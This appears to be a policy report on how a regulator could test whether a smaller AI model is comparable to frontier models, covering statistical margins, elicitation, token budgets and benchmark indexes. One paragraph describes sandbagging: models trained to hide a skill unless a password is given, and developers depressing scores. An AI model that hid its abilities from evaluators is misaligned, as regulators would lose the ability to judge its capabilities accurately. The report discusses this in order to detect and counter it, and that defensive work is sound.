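The small model in the example passes none of these tests. A finding of "no significant difference" would not show that the models are equally good, because asking fewer questions makes a real gap easier to miss. A conventional test of difference detects a gap only when it reaches about 9 points with 198 questions, or about 18 points with 50.

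With 2,000 questions and the same scores, the interval narrows to between 6.4 and 1.6 points worse. The small model is now clearly worse than the reference, but the gap could still be on either side of the 5-point margin. An assessor who chose the margin after seeing these results could get any verdict, because a 7-point margin would make the model comparable and a 1.5-point margin would show that it falls short.

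Conversely, a gap can be real but small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, detected a difference between the two languages for four models, but each was at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

A narrow interval is not evidence that two models are equally capable if the test doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. The European Medicines Agency warns that an insensitive trial makes treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of falsely declaring them equivalent. The same happens on a saturated benchmark, where all the best models score near the maximum. In drug trials, a placebo group provides a check on the trial's sensitivity. An assessor of AI models could similarly include a third model already known to be weaker, and discard the comparison if the test failed to separate it from the reference.

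### Comparing answers question by question

The formula above treats the scores as if the models had answered different questions. When both answer the same ones, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and changes the gap much less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for this paired comparison as

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two models' scores (3.4 and 3.3 points in the example), and r is the correlation between their results on individual questions. If r is 0.5, the models are both right or both wrong on about 154 of the 198 questions. The reference model alone is right on about 26, and the small model alone on about 18. Only these 44 disagreements contribute to the gap. The standard error of the gap falls from 4.7 points, its value when r is 0, to 3.3.

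| Questions | Comparison | Standard error | 90% interval for the small model | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | Unpaired | 4.7 | 11.7 worse to 3.7 better | Undecided |
| 198 | Paired | 3.3 | 9.4 worse to 1.4 better | Undecided |
| 2,000 | Unpaired | 1.5 | 6.4 to 1.6 worse | Undecided |
| 2,000 | Paired | 1.0 | 5.7 to 2.3 worse | Undecided |
| 8,000 | Paired | 0.5 | 4.9 to 3.1 worse | Yes |

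A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, so an assessor should calculate it for the models being compared.

Pairing saves a lot of questions, but settling this case would still take many because a gap of 4 points is so close to the 5-point margin. The last row of the table also assumes that the measured gap stays at exactly 4. If the true gap were 4 points, an assessor would need about 13,400 paired questions for an 80% chance of proving that it was under 5. If the models were equally capable and disagreed about as often, 540 would be enough. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the number of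 questions needed only if the true gap were zero. If the true gap were 4 points, no number of questions could prove it was under 2.5.

Averaging several answers to each question also makes smaller gaps detectable. A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and pairing can't remove this random variation because the two models don't share it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that for most pairs of models it is larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, an unpaired comparison can detect a gap of about 11 points, a paired one about 8, and a paired one with averaging between 2 and 4. Miller calculates that taking ten answers per question instead of one could reduce the detectable gap on a paired test of 198 questions from 13.2 points to 7.5.

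Other problems make the true uncertainty larger than these formulas give. Questions often come in groups, such as several about the same passage, and a group provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. Kotawala compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro with the next one down. The benchmark's 12,032 questions were too few to separate four of the nine pairs reliably, or six of them when Kotawala treated each subject as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the unpaired example, the true standard error would be between 8 and 12 points.

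Undecided results are common even for nearly identical models. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 tests, using a 2-point margin. Among the newer models, 17% of the tests established equivalence, 6% detected a difference and 78% did neither (a few did both).

### Who bears the doubt

When the interval includes the margin, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the AI Act, the Commission bears it for models below the compute threshold and the provider bears it for models above, so with the result of 66% against 70%, a model would be covered only if it was above the threshold.

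The size of the test determines how often each rule goes wrong. If the regulator has to prove that a model is within 5 points of the reference, using 198 unpaired questions, the model is covered only if it scores about 2.7 points *higher* than the reference. A model exactly as capable as the reference would therefore escape coverage about 70% of the time. If the provider instead has to prove that its model is more than 5 points worse, the model has to score about 12.7 points lower to be exempt. A model that was truly 10 points worse would remain covered about 70% of the time. With 2,000 paired questions, both error rates fall to around one in a thousand.

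The two errors cause different harms. If the rules exempt a capable model, nobody has to test it for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft, and if its developer has published the parameters, correcting the error later won't remove the copies already made. If the rules cover a harmless model, its developer pays for tests and reports that protect nobody. Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups unable to undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products.

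A regulator could weigh these harms explicitly. If failing to cover a capable model is four times as bad as burdening a harmless one, it makes sense to cover any model with more than a 20% chance of being comparable. If burdening a harmless model is twice as bad as missing a capable one, the threshold should be 67%. In the 198-question example, the model's chance of being comparable is about 58%, assuming that every size of gap was equally plausible beforehand. A regulator using the 20% threshold would therefore cover the model, while one using the 67% threshold would not, even if they agreed on the evidence.

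The burden of proof also affects who gathers more evidence. If unclear results leave a model outside the rules, its developer gains from short, noisy tests and has little reason to help the regulator run longer ones. If unclear results leave the model covered, the developer has a reason to pay for more test questions, and it usually has the best access to the model. This favours placing the burden on developers, at least on those that can afford the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically expert regulators grant exemptions quickly, which would make it less serious to cover a harmless model by mistake.

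## Eliciting comparable performance from both models

In the trial run for the Commission's research centre, DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 came fifth, although DeepSeek had made R1 by further training V3's pretrained base to reason.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 49.9% | 76.3% | about 10% |
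| GPQA-diamond | 7.1% | 55.1% | about 25% |
| MATH, hardest level | 26.5% | 66.2% | near 0 |
| HumanEval | 22.6% | 88.4% | near 0 |

R1's GPQA-diamond score alone should have raised suspicion, because it was lower than random guessing would produce. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the elicitation of R1 broken and warn that their table may contain other such cases. QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from Alibaba, is probably one, since it scored 80.5% on HumanEval but only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro. A test with more than GPQA-diamond's 198 questions wouldn't have helped, because R1 would still have run out of tokens.

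A model's score depends on its prompt, its tools, any fine-tuning for the task, and its budget for each answer. Even the wording of the prompt can matter. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, supplies a prompt for its model GLM-5.2 that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), scores on three mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without that prompt. That drop alone could use up a 5-point margin.

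Models doing multi-step tasks also need a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

### Equal conditions or best conditions

An assessor can test both models with the same prompt, scaffold, tools and token limit. This shows which model does better in that setup. The assessor can instead give each model the conditions that suit it best, which shows how much each can do when used skillfully.

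The AI Act's test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A model has an ability even if it shows it only with the right prompt, so testing each model under its best conditions fits the legal question better. The EU's Code of Practice also supports this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential misusers could manage and to the model's expected use. The measures it lists include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and more computation for each answer.

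Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer to test models under more nearly equal conditions. On question-and-answer benchmarks, they tell every model to reason step by step and give it no worked examples. They give every model a command line, Python and an editing tool on agent benchmarks. They argue that the best possible scaffold is unnecessary because the regulator only needs to know the relative differences between models. This works if a modest scaffold lowers both models' scores by about the same amount.

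Using the same scaffold for both models may not make the comparison fair. Starace ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve web research and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. Planning with several roles beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5, so an assessor who used only ReAct would have underestimated Opus.

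The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of scaffolding alone. ReAct also used a different web browsing tool, and Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures gives a gap of 14 points. He also switched off the models' reasoning modes.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found much smaller effects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It compared its own general scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. When METR resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

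The scaffold's effect also depends on what the benchmark rewards. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, the choice of commercial scaffold changed how many spreadsheets passed but made little difference to the accuracy of the numbers. An assessor can't know the size of the effect in advance, so it makes sense to pilot at least two scaffolds on both models.

CAISI combined the two approaches in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It held the scaffold and token budgets equal for all models, but ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended system prompt, context length and thinking level. This takes little work and is easy to defend, although CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and budgets.

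### Running the comparison

For a legal decision, the assessor should report both results, with best conditions as the main one. The work can go in this order:

1. **Write the plan down.** It should name the benchmarks, the settings to try and the treatment of runs that end without an answer. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for registering such plans in advance, and two of them work at the Commission's AI Office.
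2. **Give both models the same tools.** A model that can run code or search the web has an advantage that says little about the model itself. If one model has a special tool of its own, test it with and without that tool.
3. **Set a generous token budget.** Count input, output and reasoning tokens in the same way for both models, and raise the limit until the scores stop improving.
4. **Search for better settings with equal effort.** Each model should get the same number of trial prompts and scaffolds and the same staff time. Starace notes that METR, in its main paper on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others.
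5. **Choose the settings on practice questions.** Picking the best of several prompts on the final questions rewards luck and inflates the score.
6. **Look for failures, fix them and rerun.** Scores below guessing and runs without an answer are the obvious signs.
7. **Report the conditions with the score.** Readers need the scaffold, tools, token limit, number of attempts and the share of runs that hit the limit.

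*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes many of the same steps. AISI's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot and keep test material out of the tuning. They also record techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't try them again.

To find failures, METR looked for tasks on which the specialised scaffolds did much worse than its own, and then read the transcripts. In some cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-diamond before trusting its setup for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same check would very likely have exposed the problem with R1.

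Refusals can also look like inability, since a model that declines a hacking task scores the same as one that can't do it. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI therefore ran its capability tests on versions of the leading American models with system-level safeguards switched off.

When a model reaches the token limit before answering some questions, evaluators can raise the limit and run those questions again. Leaving them out would make the score too high, because hard questions usually take more tokens and the remaining questions would be easier than the full set.

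### Performance as a curve

A single token limit gives one point on a curve. The full curve shows the score at every budget up to the limit:

score at t tokens = runs that succeed within t tokens ÷ all runs

An evaluator can draw a curve of success rate against token limit from one set of runs with a high limit by recording how many tokens each run used before it succeeded. A task that took 3 million tokens counts as a failure at a limit of 2 million and a success at 4 million. The curve may slightly understate performance at low limits, because a model told it had only 2 million tokens might have finished the task in fewer.

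In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) drew such curves at AISI for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, they ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five of the benchmarks with the same simple scaffold, and compared the score at the limit that published evaluations typically use with the score at a much higher limit.

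| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
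| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Tokens matter on the two software benchmarks too, but the gains there are small because evaluators already allow millions of them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it rests on only 12 problems.

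Some models also benefit more than others from extra tokens, which averages don't show. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. AISI also found across its tests that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. A low token limit can therefore make a weaker model look closer to the frontier than it is, and make a slow but capable model look worse.

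Raising the token limit can greatly increase a model's measured performance on cybersecurity tasks. AISI estimated the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for models at the current frontier. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

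CAISI's budgets for DeepSeek V4 Pro were modest by these standards, at 1 million tokens per task on its hacking benchmark and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI weights tokens in its own way, so its budgets aren't directly comparable with AISI's. Its finding that V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months applies to those budgets, and the lag could be longer or shorter with larger ones.

An assessor needs a rule for when to stop raising the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling:

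slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They regard growth as weak if the slope is below 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a rise of more than 0.3 points over the last doubling counts as continued growth. This rule is demanding, because with 100 tasks and five runs of each, two more successes during the last doubling are enough to exceed the limit. AISI is working on a related idea, the "minimum informative budget", which it plans to find by checking whether extra tokens still let the model solve harder tasks.

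Using more computation doesn't always help, so a model may not perform best at its highest setting. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared models with reasoning turned up against the same models with it low or off, and found no improvement in accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), more reasoning effort raised token use for both agents tested but improved quality on only some measures.

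The rules for submitting answers also affect scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and gave credit if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it wasn't. Splitting the same token budget into ten separate attempts, with credit for any success, raised the average score on that benchmark from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Credit for any success is reasonable for code, which a user can run to test, but it overstates a model's capability on questions where the user can't tell which of ten answers is right.

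### An invented example

Suppose a regulator tests a small model and a frontier model on the same 1,000 tasks, with a margin of 5 points. The models and all their scores are invented.

| Tokens per task | Small model | Frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 48% | 62% | 14 points |
| 500,000 | 59% | 67% | 8 points |
| 1 million | 64% | 69% | 5 points |
| 2 million | 68% | 70% | 2 points |
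| 4 million | 68% | 70% | 2 points |

The small model is clearly weaker at 100,000 tokens, but at 2 million it is 2 points behind. If the correlation between the models' answers is 0.5, the 90% interval runs from 4.4 points worse to 0.4 points better, which is inside the margin. Both curves are flat from 2 million tokens onwards, so there is no sign that a larger budget would raise either model's score in this setup.

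The regulator should conclude that the small model is comparable on this benchmark when it has about 2 million tokens per task, and weaker on smaller token budgets. For a law about capabilities, the first finding matters more if people could realistically pay for that many tokens. They probably could, since DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, or about $7 for 2 million.

The conclusion depends on giving the frontier model the larger budget as well. If the frontier model's score had risen to 80% at 2 million tokens, the small model would still be 12 points behind, having overtaken only the frontier model's low-budget score. Newer models gain a lot from extra tokens in AISI's tests, so a regulator should expect to see this outcome too.

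Two models that use the same number of tokens don't necessarily use the same amount of computation. Suppose the small model has 40 billion active parameters and the frontier model has 400 billion. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the small model uses 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on a task at 2 million tokens, only twice what the frontier model uses at 100,000. At 1 million tokens, the small model uses as much computation as the frontier model at 100,000, and scores 64% to the frontier model's 62%. Comparing the models at equal computation is useful for judging cost, but it doesn't show what each can do at its best.

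### Elicitation measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit for improvements made after a model's initial training. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a knowledge test may be very different achievements. They therefore asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with a larger amount C′ performs without it, then

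compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The fine-tuning therefore helped on those tests as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 20, but used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

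| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; lower elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
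| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, meaning that each improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. They ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure, and many of the figures are only lower bounds. A gain also applies only to particular tasks. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests, so it is not equivalent overall to a model trained with 3,900 times GPT-3's compute.

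Even so, the figures show that giving only one model a tool or technique could hide or create a performance gap on a single benchmark equivalent to the difference in training compute between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

Some of these techniques are now built into models, which learn in training to reason before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. It fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier GPT models. Based on this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA-diamond. Across several models and three benchmarks, the central estimate was around 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100.

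Epoch AI could separate the effects of reasoning training and thinking time in Anthropic's models because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, so each was worth roughly a factor of three. Extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. One assumption behind them is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined.

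Compute thresholds don't count this thinking time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. That hundredfold reduction is illustrative and is at the top of Epoch AI's range. A tenfold reduction is better supported, and it would be enough to bring a model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP below the European threshold.

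### Deliberate underperformance

Everything so far assumes that the tester wants a high score, but a developer may have reasons to want a low one, and could train the model to do badly on the benchmark or test it with poor settings. Models can also hold back abilities that they have. *The Elicitation Game* studies this by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, and notes that people have sometimes drawn out latent abilities long after a model's release. These problems all make scores too low, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability. The authority can address this by rerunning the tests with its own staff and some questions that the developer hasn't seen. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the authority gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claimed to use, the authority's result should prevail.

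## Averaging benchmark scores into one index

After testing both models on several benchmarks, an assessor has to combine the results. The simplest way is a weighted average, in which the weights add up to 1:

index = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₙ × scoreₙ

Anyone can check the arithmetic behind an index and see which tests raised or lowered a model's total. But the assessor chooses the tests, weights and scales, and these choices can determine whether the small model counts as comparable.

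### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, publishes a much-cited index of this kind. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, introduced in November 2026, covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, with a weight of 25% each. Artificial Analysis divides them among nine tests:

| Test | What models do | Weight | Tasks × attempts |
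|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects spread over several simulated weeks | 15% | 91 × 1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 657 × 1 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 × 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 × 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | 66 × 3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research workflows | 15% | 70 × 3 |
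| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 × 5 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalling facts (10%) without inventing answers (5%) | 15% | 3,000 × 1 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | 1,000 × 1 |

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, gives every model the same instructions without worked examples, and lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow. The effort setting still affects scores greatly. At the launch of version 5.0 in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum.

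Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 65 at maximum effort. It averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. The best open-weight model at the October launch was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 46. Artificial Analysis has since regraded CritPt, so Kimi's score may have changed slightly.

In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). The leader then had 63. Qwen was only one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). Its 52 isn't comparable to Fable's 65 on version 5, because no test carried over unchanged between the two versions.

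The headline score is a whole number with no interval beside it, but the number of tasks gives a rough idea of the error. If the tests are independent, then

standard error of the index = √(w₁² × SE₁² + … + wₙ² × SEₙ²)

For Claude Opus 5.5, this comes to about 1.5 points, using its announced scores, assuming 50% where the announcement gives none, and leaving out AA-Briefcase. Nearly all the error comes from FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which together have only 308 tasks but half the total weight. The 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience add almost nothing to the error.

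If two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.5 points, and the 90% interval extends about 2.5 points on either side. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57 in October, was therefore comparable to Claude Opus 5.5 under a 5-point margin, though it was unclear which was better. Kimi, 12 points behind, was clearly outside the margin.

### How the weights can reverse the order

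Suppose a small model and a frontier model take three benchmarks. The scores are invented.

| | Knowledge | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 80 | 62 |
| Frontier model | 74 | 70 | 66 |

| Weights (knowledge / coding / science) | Small model | Frontier model | Small model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 64 | 70 | −6 |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 68 | 70 | −2 |
| 15% / 70% / 15% | 72.8 | 70 | +2.8 |

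With a 5-point margin and no sampling error, the small model falls short under the first set of weights, is comparable under the second and leads under the third. If coding has weight w and the other two tests share the rest equally, the small model's lead is 24w − 14 points. It is comparable once coding's weight reaches 37.5% and leads once that weight exceeds about 58%. An assessor can publish these thresholds to show how much the result depends on the weights. If one model had scored higher on all three tests, it would have led under any weights.

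Real models are just as uneven. Raschka lists the open-weight Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, with a total of 26.0. Raising knowledge work to 40% and cutting the others to 20% each would lift the total to 29.0, while giving science 40% instead would lower it to 23.4. Neither set of weights is wrong. Artificial Analysis chose its weights to reflect how people use models today, but a regulator worried about misuse might give science more weight.

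The choice of tests can matter even more than how they are weighted. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. If models within 5 points of each other were considered comparable, these two would have been comparable on the old version but not on the new one.

The company's separate Progress Index, designed for comparing models over time, could support a different conclusion. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, which would put Kimi well within the one-year lag that Brundage and colleagues propose for their definition of the frontier.

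### Scales and missing scores

Five points do not mean the same on every test, so an assessor may want to rescale the scores before averaging. One method corrects for guessing:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

Guessing earns 25% on GPQA, so correcting for it widens the gap between the two larger Llama models from 4.4 points to 5.9, which exceeds a 5-point margin.

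The scoring rule can widen a gap between two models much further. On GDP.pdf, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for the task, and the average task has about 13. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would pass 34% of the tasks, while one that did so 87% of the time would pass 16%. A 5-point gap in criteria met would become an 18-point gap in the score that enters the index.

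AA-Briefcase reports its results as Elo ratings, which summarise head-to-head comparisons, so they have to be converted before they can be averaged with other scores. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%. Dividing by a larger number would have shrunk the differences between models and reduced AA-Briefcase's influence on the index, even at the same official weight of 15%.

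Other indexes use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the average. This gives each test a similar spread, but makes every score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a dozen weak models could change the measured gap between two strong ones.

Missing scores cause a more obvious problem. If the small model in the example had no knowledge score, averaging its other two tests would raise its index from 64 to 71, above the frontier model's 70. Leaving out knowledge for both models is fairer, but still gives the small model a lead of 71 to 68, because the missing test was its worst. A developer could exploit this by withholding a bad result. A composite by aidanvyas redistributes one missing component's weight among the others in fixed proportions, which works well only if the model would have scored about as well on the missing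 test.

Artificial Analysis mostly avoids missing scores by running all the tests itself, but it must still decide how to score a model that can't handle part of a test. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, 272 of which include images. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't read images only the text and grades them on all 1,000 questions. If such a model would have answered 60% of the image questions correctly with the pictures but gets none right without them, it loses 16 points on the test and 1.6 on the index. That penalty is reasonable for a measure of general capability, but too harsh if the regulator cares only about text. When different models have taken different tests, item response theory can combine their results.

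### Saturated, faulty and leaked questions

RedMonk (2026) classes the school mathematics test GSM8K as fully saturated. When scores cluster near the maximum in this way, including the test in an average makes the models more likely to be judged equivalent. Suppose both invented models scored 97 on a fourth test. With equal weights, the small model's average deficit would shrink from 6 points to 4.5 and fall within the margin, even though its scores on the other three tests had not changed.

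Artificial Analysis therefore keeps replacing tests. In 2026, it dropped MMLU-Pro in January and GPQA-diamond in September. Hobbhahn and colleagues had used both in their trial for the Commission's research centre. It also cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40 by removing those that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining problems and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. If both could solve the 30 removed problems, the 27-point gap would be about 15 points on the full set.

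Faulty questions and graders are harder to notice. A wrong answer key limits the score even a perfect model can reach, so an assessor should look for questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Artificial Analysis raised the time limit on one coding test from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs were failing. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the graders on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one gained 2.7 points, more than half of a 5-point margin.

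A leak occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. If a model could solve 60% of a test without having seen any of it, memorising the answers to an eighth of the questions would raise its score to 65%. On GPQA-diamond, an eighth is about 25 questions. A developer can search its training data for copies of test questions before training on it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and matching problems in different words. Outsiders can seldom do this, since most developers keep their training data secret.

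Evaluators can compare results on public and private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The difference could come from leaked test questions, heavier preparation for well-known tests, or private benchmarks that cover skills in which open models are weaker.

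Private data or held-out answers now account for 60% of the Intelligence Index. The test-by-test results don't fit well with the idea that leaks had inflated open models' scores on version 4.3, because Kimi's largest deficits in October were on two tests with public questions, HLE-Diamond (31 points) and Terminal-Bench-Science (29 points). Harder tests with more room at the top probably account for some of the change since version 4.3.

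### Giving every model the same preparation

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's questions, for example by including many multiple-choice exercises in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They show that it can make one model look better than another of equal training compute, though they don't regard it as cheating.

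They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had been through pretraining but not post-training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began reporting such practices, by fitting the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is the rate at which they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

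The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, going through it three times. The multiple-choice material was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens), and the mathematics material was about 600,000 problems (200 million tokens). For Llama 3 8B, the multiple-choice practice amounted to about 0.0006% of its pretraining tokens. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage on both tests was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, and some of them had scored no better than guessing before the practice.

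Two further experiments support the explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models on the practice material gave them an advantage over the rest similar to the newer models' advantage, and further fine-tuning all of them on it removed that advantage. The second experiment changed the questions to a "cloze" format, in which the model doesn't see a list of options and the evaluator takes whichever answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question.

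| Test and format | Newer models' advantage at equal compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | About 7 points |
| MMLU, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Large, similar to MMLU |

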